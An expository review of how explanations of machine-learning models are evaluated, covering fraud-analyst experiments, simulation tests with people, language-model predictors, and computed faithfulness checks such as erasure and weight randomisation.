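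The three analysts reviewed some payments with only the transaction data, some with the model's score added, and some with the score and an explanation added. Each explanation listed the six input variables that had most affected the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from three feature attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are both for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP, which divides the credit between variables by a rule from cooperative game theory.

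In 2022 Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same shop, analysts and methods, but with new payments for each analyst. To make the task more like the analysts' work, they lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half in the 2021 sample to 15%, the actual rate among reviewed payments, and now let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. They also used 500 payments per condition, up from 200 or 300, and added explanations with randomly chosen or plainly irrelevant variables, such as the seconds in a payment's time stamp.

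They also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it treats a wrongly refused customer and an undetected fraud as equally bad, and a $10 payment as equal to a $1,000 one. Their alternative, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions. With the values the team chose,

*regret = (3 × fraud accepted + 0.8 × good sales refused) / (4 × all good sales)*

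where every quantity is in dollars. The 4 counts the sale itself plus three times its value in later purchases. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The 3 reflects what the analysts said about how much worse it is to miss a fraud.

Accuracy and regret can rank the same decisions differently. Suppose an analyst accepts 100 payments of equal value without looking, and 15 are fraudulent. The analyst is right 85% of the time, which is better than the accuracy in every condition of the 2022 experiment, but the regret is 45/340, or about 13%, which is worse than in every condition.

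| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random variables | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
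| With irrelevant variables | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2022, the score made analysts faster and more accurate but didn't significantly reduce regret. They refused fewer good customers but caught almost the same share of fraud, 49.3% compared with 48.6%. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from the team's assumption that passing a payment to a senior colleague added ten minutes. Analysts did this less often with the score (2.2% of payments, down from 5.9%).

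None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The sham explanations, which were random or irrelevant, led to similar decisions, even though the analysts rated their information as much poorer.

The analysts' confidence was also a poor guide to their performance. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but regret was highest with LIME. If the team had asked the analysts only for their opinions, LIME would have looked like a success.

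### Which design choices mattered?

The two studies' findings on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggested when they presented their results as drastically different from the earlier ones. They wrote that Jesus and colleagues had credited explanations with a statistically significant gain in accuracy in 2021, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The clearest reversal was in the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022.

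The share of fraud explains part of the difference. In 2021 the analysts accepted most payments, which works well when most payments are legitimate but produces many errors when half are fraudulent. If they had made errors at the same rates on each type of payment in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. The 2021 paper's main result, that analysts were most accurate with data alone, therefore depends on the artificial sample.

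The same calculation still leaves the score with the lowest accuracy, so the share of fraud can't be the only cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic sample may also have clashed with the analysts' expectations and changed how they judged payments. Chance may also have played a part. The 2021 team planned its samples to detect differences of 15 points, while the apparent gains from explanations were between 5 and 9 points. It also used a 10% threshold for significance, so the score's harm to accuracy counted as significant with a p-value of 0.08.

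Both teams also introduced the data, the score and the explanations in that order, so practice may account for some of the changes between stages. In the 2022 study, analysts saw the TreeSHAP explanations first and the sham ones last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the analysts might have become better at ignoring explanations by then. Nobody changed one part of the design at a time, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

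### Where the evidence stands in 2026

The results are still mixed, and much of the research is weak. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a randomised experiment with 118 people. It compared three types of explanation, and counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and better results on those measures do not show that diagnosis improved.

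Explanations can also change how much people agree with a model, which helps only if the model is right when they agree. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with software that predicts how business processes will unfold. Counterfactual explanations raised participants' agreement with the model even in the low-accuracy group, from 3.16 to 3.48, while feature-importance explanations lowered it in both the low- and high-accuracy groups.

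Some tests now described as application-grounded are very small. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) had three specialists assess a tool that shows several kinds of explanation side by side, and described this as closest to the application-grounded category. The specialists found the tool useful for identifying influential variables and avoiding too much trust in predictions. Their opinions are helpful for improving the tool, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues also studied only three fraud analysts, but scored thousands of the analysts' decisions.

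*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts, and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In a second experiment, where people judged the sentiment of texts, explanations made little difference.

### What can a null result mean?

The 2025 reanalysis offers one way to tell why explanations fail. The researchers estimated the best performance possible using only people's unaided answers, and the best possible using the explanations as well. For the sentiment task the two estimates were almost the same, which means the explanations added little to what people already knew. The researchers suggest testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people lack.

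The fraud results may have a similar cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, and so could save them time but not give them new information. The analysts also mainly reviewed the payments with the least certain model scores, where a list of the variables behind the score may be least useful.

In other cases the interface may be the problem. The analysts said that explanations helped them decide where to look, but that they wanted to check the reasons against the rest of the data and past decisions. One asked for everything important in a single window, to avoid scrolling. A good explanation could fail in the experiment because it was one more thing to read. The analysts also received no feedback on their mistakes between stages, as they would at work, so they had little chance to learn when to trust an explanation.

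A method that fails at one task may still suit another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Moving from mythos to diagnostics*, compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray helps a doctor find a broken bone and a heart monitor helps detect an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. They want researchers to first agree on a narrow problem with the people who have it, then choose and test a method. On this view, the fraud experiments show that three methods didn't help with one decision, but the same methods might still help an engineer find a fault in the model.

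### What this kind of test costs

Paying participants is not necessarily the main expense. Jacobs and colleagues recruited clinicians through social media in two days and gave each a $20 gift card, about $4,800 for the 240 who finished. But they also needed specialists to rate the drugs and write the prescribing rules, and the clinicians spent only a short time on invented patients.

Experiments on real work are harder to arrange. The 2022 fraud experiment needed 3,500 reviews, which took up to about 60 hours of the analysts' time, and access to a company's data and the model it was using. Only three expert analysts were available, so the team couldn't assign different people to different conditions or find out whether less experienced analysts benefit more from explanations.

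All this work covered three explanation methods on one task, or three cells of the matrix that Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped researchers would fill. The 2021 and 2022 experiments would have produced different values for those cells, because the results also depended on the fraud rate, the cost of each error and the choices available to the analysts. A shared repository of tasks would have to hold these details constant too, or its entries would not be comparable.

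## What do simplified tasks reveal about how well people understand a model?

Human-grounded evaluation avoids most of the practical difficulties of the fraud experiments. It uses a simplified version of the real task that lay people can do, so researchers can recruit hundreds of participants online and control details such as the length of an explanation.

A simplified task has no patient or payment whose outcome shows whether an explanation worked, so something else has to count as success. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a measure that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. They suggested three tasks:

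- In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what must change in the input for the model to give a different output.

Forced choice quantifies the "you'll know it when you see it" standard of interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described it as a basic test of face validity. The simulation tasks are stricter because they have right answers. If someone claims that a loan model would have accepted an applicant with a slightly higher income, the researcher can check by raising the income and running the model again.

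### Scoring a simulation test

People can often predict a model's output without any explanation, because they know something about the subject. A simulation score therefore compares their accuracy in two conditions:

*score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a researcher chooses 10 applications that it got right and 10 that it got wrong. One participant predicts the model's output for all 20, studies explanations of its decisions on other applications, and then predicts its output for the same 20 again. The numbers in this table are invented.

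| Invented results | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output predicted, where the model was right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Model's output predicted, where the model was wrong | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +4 |
| Accuracy about the model's output | 11 of 20 (55%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | +20 points |
| Accuracy about who really repaid | 15 of 20 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −20 points |

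The participant has learned to anticipate four more of the model's mistakes, which is what someone looking for flaws needs. Their score rises by 20 points when their answers are compared with the model's output, but falls by 20 points when they are compared with the truth, because correctly predicting a wrong output means giving a false answer about the applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore specified that people should simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output".

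The mix of cases matters too. If the model had been right about 18 of the 20 applicants, a good judge of borrowers who knew nothing about the model could have scored 90%. With 10 right and 10 wrong, the same person would score 50%, no better than guessing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their cases this way. They also explained one set of cases and tested people on another. In the 2017 version of forward simulation, people see an explanation of the same case they have to predict, which is a flaw because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME's even include the model's predicted output.

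A low score on a simplified task can mean that people misread the explanation, or that they understood it but it described the model inaccurately. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares a user's prediction with the outputs of both the AI system and the simpler model used to explain it. If the prediction matches the simpler model but not the system, the user understood the explanation, but the explanation was unfaithful to the system.

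### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Doshi-Velez and Kim took their example of forward simulation from research on topic models, which find themes in large collections of text. A topic model represents each topic as a list of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. One topic found in a collection of *New York Times* articles gave high probabilities to "play", "film", "movie" and "theater", so a reader would probably call it entertainment.

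Researchers usually judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents, and printed a few sensible topics to suggest that the others made sense too. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) instead tested the topics on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. People saw a topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, and picked the word that didn't belong. Most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess. The intruder was always improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare.

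Eight people did each task, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen text best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the words that appeared in a document had an average rank of 852 in the correlated model's predictions, against 930 for latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats topics as nearly independent. Yet people did worst on the correlated model's topics and usually did best on those from latent Dirichlet allocation.

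A better statistical fit therefore did not guarantee topics that made more sense to people. The test may explain some of this mismatch, though. Chang and colleagues suggested that the intruder sometimes came from a topic closely related to the one being tested, which is more likely in a model with correlated topics. Such an intruder is hard to spot even if the topic is coherent.

Word intrusion is also an odd example of forward simulation, because people can spot "apple" in a list of animals without knowing anything about the model. Chang and colleagues encouraged participants to rely on their own opinions. Doshi-Velez and Kim reasoned that people who can tell a model's true output from a corrupted version have understood the true one, but the test measures whether a topic matches a category people already have. A topic based on a real pattern that nobody has a name for would fail. The same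 limitation affects the intrusion tests researchers now run on features inside neural networks.

### What makes an explanation hard to use?

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed five properties that might affect how useful a method's explanations are, and offered them as hypotheses to test on simplified tasks:

- the form of the cognitive chunks, which may be raw inputs, concepts that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases) or prototypes;
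- the number of chunks;
- compositionality, meaning whether the chunks have a structure, such as a hierarchy, that limits how much a person has to process at once;
- how the chunks combine, for example whether raising one input always pushes the output in the same direction;
- how well people understand uncertainty and randomness.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested the effects of number and structure. They cited the psychologist George Miller's argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory, where one item may be a complex chunk. For example, CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI, NSA.

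The explanations were sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, which no participant could know about beforehand. Each question concerned a different alien, to discourage people from carrying over what they had learned. Participants saw the rules and some observations about the alien. In the simulation task, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked someone else's recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation suited the alien.

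The team recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each of six experiments. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900. They wanted to remove people rushing through for the payment, but as a result, their findings describe people who could already do the task fairly well.

| What varied | Values tested | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, recipes |
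|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the rule set | 2, 5 or 10 | 1.2 per line | 1.0 per line |
| Terms in each line's output | 2 or 5 | 2.4 per term | 1.6 per term |
| New concepts | 1, 3 or 5 | 6.0 per concept | 5.9 per concept |
| Leaving concepts unnamed inside the rules | unnamed or defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Times each input condition appears | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1.9 per repetition | 0.9 per repetition |

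New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds. Repetition had no significant effect. The number of lines and the number of output terms had significant effects in only one of the two settings. According to the paper's text, that setting was the recipes, but the p-values in its table suggest it was the medicines.

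Lage and colleagues expected people to answer faster when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name. Participants answered more slowly, and the team suggested that separate definitions might make the rules harder to scan. This is evidence against the idea that structure reduces the load on the reader, but only for concepts the reader has just met. A doctor who already thinks in terms of neurological disorders doesn't have to look up the definition. Each question also required every concept, so nobody could save time by skipping one.

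None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and suspected that this was why the effects appeared in response time instead. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had reported a similar pattern, with more complex explanations taking longer but making little difference to accuracy. In the 2019 study, however, participants made more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions and usually took longer to answer them.

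When the chunks in an explanation are concepts, research also suggests a fairly low limit on how many to include. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts in an explanation, and that people were most accurate with no more than 8.

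Lage and colleagues wrote the alien rules by hand, without a machine learning model, and participants could treat the rules as a complete and accurate description of the system. The experiments therefore measure how easily people can apply an explanation, not whether a real method would produce a faithful one.

### Do existing methods help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal tested real methods on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

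Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor finds a rule under which the model will very probably give the same output. A prototype method shows the typical case most similar to the input, and a decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that change the output. A composite method combines LIME with these three.

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an edited version of an input and predicted what the model would output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted people to find the edit themselves, but predicting the effect of a given edit is easier to test at scale.

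The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The film and income columns combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data, so each response counts in two columns.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
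| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 (significant) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 (significant) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about one even if no method worked. The experiment was too small to rule out modest benefits, since most of the confidence intervals extended 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimate. All five methods had positive estimates in the counterfactual test, where students could see the explanation beside the input. In the forward test, students had to remember what they learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

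An accurate explanation may not help people predict how a model will respond to an edited input. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the review negative after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes. Anchor explained the original rating by the presence of "bittersweet", which gave readers no basis for predicting the rating once the word was gone. LIME gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04 and attributed 0.91 to the baseline, so readers had no reason to expect any of the edits to matter. After students saw the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

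Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output, on a scale of 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted success. For the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite received some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on accuracy. This is a reason to be careful with forced choice, which also records people's opinions of an explanation, although Hase and Bansal didn't test it.

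### Does predicting a model lead to better decisions?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues measured both simulation and decisions in experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments using a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The models gave the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

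In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately. People who could see the eight-input model's weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Researchers often call both kinds of model interpretable, but showing people the weights helped only when there were two.

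Being able to simulate the model more accurately didn't help people use it better. Participants who saw the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-input black box, although accepting the predictions would have made them more accurate on average.

The third experiment used another measure, the weight of advice. This is the distance a person's estimate moves after they see a prediction, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the prediction. Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

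The models had a flaw visible in their weights. They added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. In the third, where people had estimated every price before they saw the model, the difference disappeared.

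Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment's unusual layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again than people who didn't. With the warning, there was no significant difference. The results are consistent with information overload, though they come from lay people using one simple model.

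The researchers had found the flaw by reading the model's weights, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit it. Similarly, in the asthma case, people recognised a danger by studying a readable rule and thinking about how it would be used. Participants working through a dozen apartments had less reason to look for flaws. A transparent model may therefore be more useful to someone checking it before release than to someone using it for repeated decisions.

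### Language models that explain themselves

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers make the models more predictable. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A model answered the first question, and Hong and Roth collected several kinds of explanation for the answer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation and once with one. The score was the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the first model's real answer, including cases where it declined to answer.

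The explanations came from three small open-weight models, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the score by 18 to 24 points, while a justification written after answering raised it by only 3 to 4.5. Hong and Roth also used a feature attribution method to find the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer. Naming the most influential sentence raised the score by 10 to 17 points, but naming single words had almost no effect. Having a second language model rewrite the attributions more fluently added only about 2 points.

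Hong and Roth found that one model's step-by-step reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24 points to the scores for predicting Llama itself and an average of 18 for the other two models. Much of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning therefore came from information about the passage, which would help anyone predict any competent model.

In one of their successful examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention this office, only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. The explanation nearly gave the answer away, a problem Hase and Bansal had warned about.

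The predictor was also a language model, which makes the test much cheaper but leaves open whether people would benefit in the same way. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and a smaller Mistral model with human judges on a task with two species of iris. The judges saw a flower's measurements with a LIME explanation, a comparison with similar flowers or no explanation, then named the species and rated the explanation on five statements, such as whether they trusted it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the language models could assess explanations on the subjective ratings but were not ready to replace people.

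The language models were instructed to identify the flower's species from the explanation alone. The 2017 definition of forward simulation instead requires predicting the classifier's output, which differs from the true species whenever the classifier is wrong. The task was also very simple, so it gives limited guidance about explanations of larger systems.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with a language model because they wanted statistical models that AI agents can interpret when they analyse data. Their score is the share of tests that the language model passes when it sees only a printed description of a fitted model. For example, given the equation *y* = 2.98*x*<sub>0</sub> + 1.97*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.03*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01, it might have to work out the prediction when *x*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97.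 In other tests, it has to identify the most important input or find an input value that would produce a given output.

A coding agent then wrote and revised model classes to improve both this score and predictive accuracy. Singh and colleagues kept 157 of their 200 tests out of the search, to check that the agent hadn't simply learned to print the answers. On these 157 tests, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. TabPFN, a neural network that predicted better than any other baseline, scored 0.17. One of the new models scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

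They also checked whether the score was worth improving. Four AI agents used the new models to answer research questions about 13 datasets, and scored 8% to 73% higher on this benchmark than with standard tools. GPT-4o graded the analyses against those of human experts. This links a simplified test to a practical task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked, but with agents in place of people. A description that GPT-4o can use to calculate a prediction may still be too long or complicated for a person.

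## When can a computed score replace a test with people?

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores an explanation with a formula, without human participants. A researcher might count the inputs a model uses, measure the depth of a decision tree, or compute how closely an explanation matches the model it describes. This is attractive because even simplified experiments with people take time and money and usually need an ethics board's approval. Researchers can also program a computer to search for the model that scores best on the formula.

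Doshi-Velez and Kim reserved computed scores mainly for model classes and simplicity penalties that experiments with people had already validated. They also accepted these scores when a method was immature or when such experiments would be unethical.

Earlier experiments with people are the strongest justification for using a computed score. If experiments have shown that people can use rule lists of a certain length, a researcher who finds a more accurate list of the same length doesn't need to repeat them. If experiments have shown that shorter lists are easier to use, a method that produces shorter lists without losing accuracy is an improvement.

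The two exceptions are looser. Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't say when a method stops being immature, so researchers could claim immaturity for years. Ethical objections rarely rule out every experiment. It may be wrong to let an untested explanation guide the treatment of real patients, but in the antidepressant experiment clinicians chose drugs for invented patients, so the bad advice harmed nobody.

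### What sparsity and tree depth assume

A researcher who calls a model more interpretable because it uses 5 inputs instead of 10, without evidence from people, is assuming that fewer inputs help the intended readers with their task and that every input takes about the same effort to understand. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the weights of a two-input model were best at predicting its output but didn't use the model any better, so sparsity was a good proxy only for how well people could predict the output.

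The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and an answer. A tree of yes-or-no questions with depth *d* can contain anywhere from *d* to 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 questions. At depth 10, nobody has to answer more than 10 questions about a single case, but the whole tree can have up to 1,023. Someone checking one loan decision needs to follow only one path, while someone looking for unfair rules has to read the whole tree. A researcher who uses depth as the proxy is therefore assuming that readers want to check single decisions.

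Sparse models can also be unstable. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, advise against interpreting the weights of a sparse model if small changes to the data change which inputs it uses. Suppose a patient's body weight and waist size carry almost the same information. The sparsity penalty may keep body weight and drop waist size, then do the opposite after training on slightly different records. The two models are equally sparse, but readers would draw different conclusions about which measurement matters.

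### Measuring faithfulness by removing inputs

Sparsity and depth are proxies for how easily people can use an explanation. Other scores measure faithfulness. For feature attribution, a common approach is erasure, in which a researcher removes the inputs that the attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and measures the change in its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe two measures based on this idea, which researchers can calculate as follows:

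*comprehensiveness = output on the full input − output without the top-ranked inputs*

*sufficiency = output on the full input − output on the top-ranked inputs alone*

Suppose a model gives the review "slow start, wonderful ending" a 90% chance of being positive, and an attribution ranks "wonderful" highest. Removing that word lowers the chance to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 55 points. Keeping only that word gives 85%, so sufficiency is 5 points. Because comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low, the attribution seems to have found the word that mattered. If it had ranked "ending" highest, removing that word might have changed the output by only 2 points.

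Erasure can also give a low score to a correct explanation. It assumes that inputs contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe as common but don't necessarily endorse. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough to make the model call the review positive, removing one barely changes the model's output. An attribution that correctly ranks "wonderful" first would then have a comprehensiveness near zero.

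The researcher must also decide what to put in place of a removed input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common reference points for attribution methods, including zero, the average value and a blurred copy of an image. An altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs.

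According to Sarpong and Commey, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The methods also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to the different assumptions each method makes in defining importance. If they are right, two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, and a method may score well on faithfulness partly because it shares the score's assumptions.

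### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

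They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also shouldn't score explanations against the correct answers to the task, since a good method has to explain the model's mistakes too.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating users' success as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. But the highlights misrepresent which parts of the text influenced the model. An explanation can therefore help users in an application-grounded test even if it is unfaithful.

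They would also test models that researchers describe as inherently interpretable. Some language-processing networks compute attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this. A short linear model is a safer case because its weights are the whole calculation, while attention weights are only one part of a much longer one.

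Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. But they want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than stop explaining black boxes. Researchers could then say when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### What happens when the weights are random?

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image that highlights the pixels a method scores as important. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including Kim, tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned, because randomising the weights erases what it learned.

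They compared several methods based on the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The plain gradient map and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, both changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change however much of the network they randomised. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

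Other methods' maps changed in ways that someone judging them by eye would have missed. One of these methods multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. A black pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bright digit on a black background survives. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. But when the team counted the sign of each score, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

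The team also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that if an explanation of CT scan diagnoses stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not explain how the scans related to the correct diagnoses. They also found that a simple edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

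According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had performed very well on other computed metrics. A researcher who relied on those metrics might therefore have chosen a method that ignored the model.

A map can pass the test without being right, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights. For example, a method that printed the weights in scrambled order would pass but explain nothing.

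Failing a sanity check may also be less conclusive than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different for a random network. Both methods passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

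*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the original idea in arguing that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong.

### Where does faithfulness fit in the taxonomy?

Erasure and weight randomisation involve no participants, so they would count as functionally-grounded under the 2017 taxonomy. The main condition for using such tests is earlier validation with people. Experiments with people can show that short lists are easier to use, but the condition doesn't suit erasure and weight randomisation, because a person's opinion cannot show that an attribution is true. To validate a faithfulness score, researchers need models whose workings they already know, at least in part. The images with two objects are a step in this direction, because the researchers knew which object determined the label.

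| Score | What the researcher computes | What it stands for | What could validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of inputs or weights the model uses | How easily people can use the model | Tests with people on the intended kind of task |
| Tree depth | Longest path from the first question to an answer | How easily people can follow one decision | Tests with people on the intended kind of task |
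| Erasure | Change in output after removing the top-ranked inputs | Whether the attribution names the inputs that mattered | Models built to rely on known inputs |
| Weight randomisation | Change in the explanation after randomising the weights | Whether the explanation depends on what the model learned | Models built to rely on known inputs |

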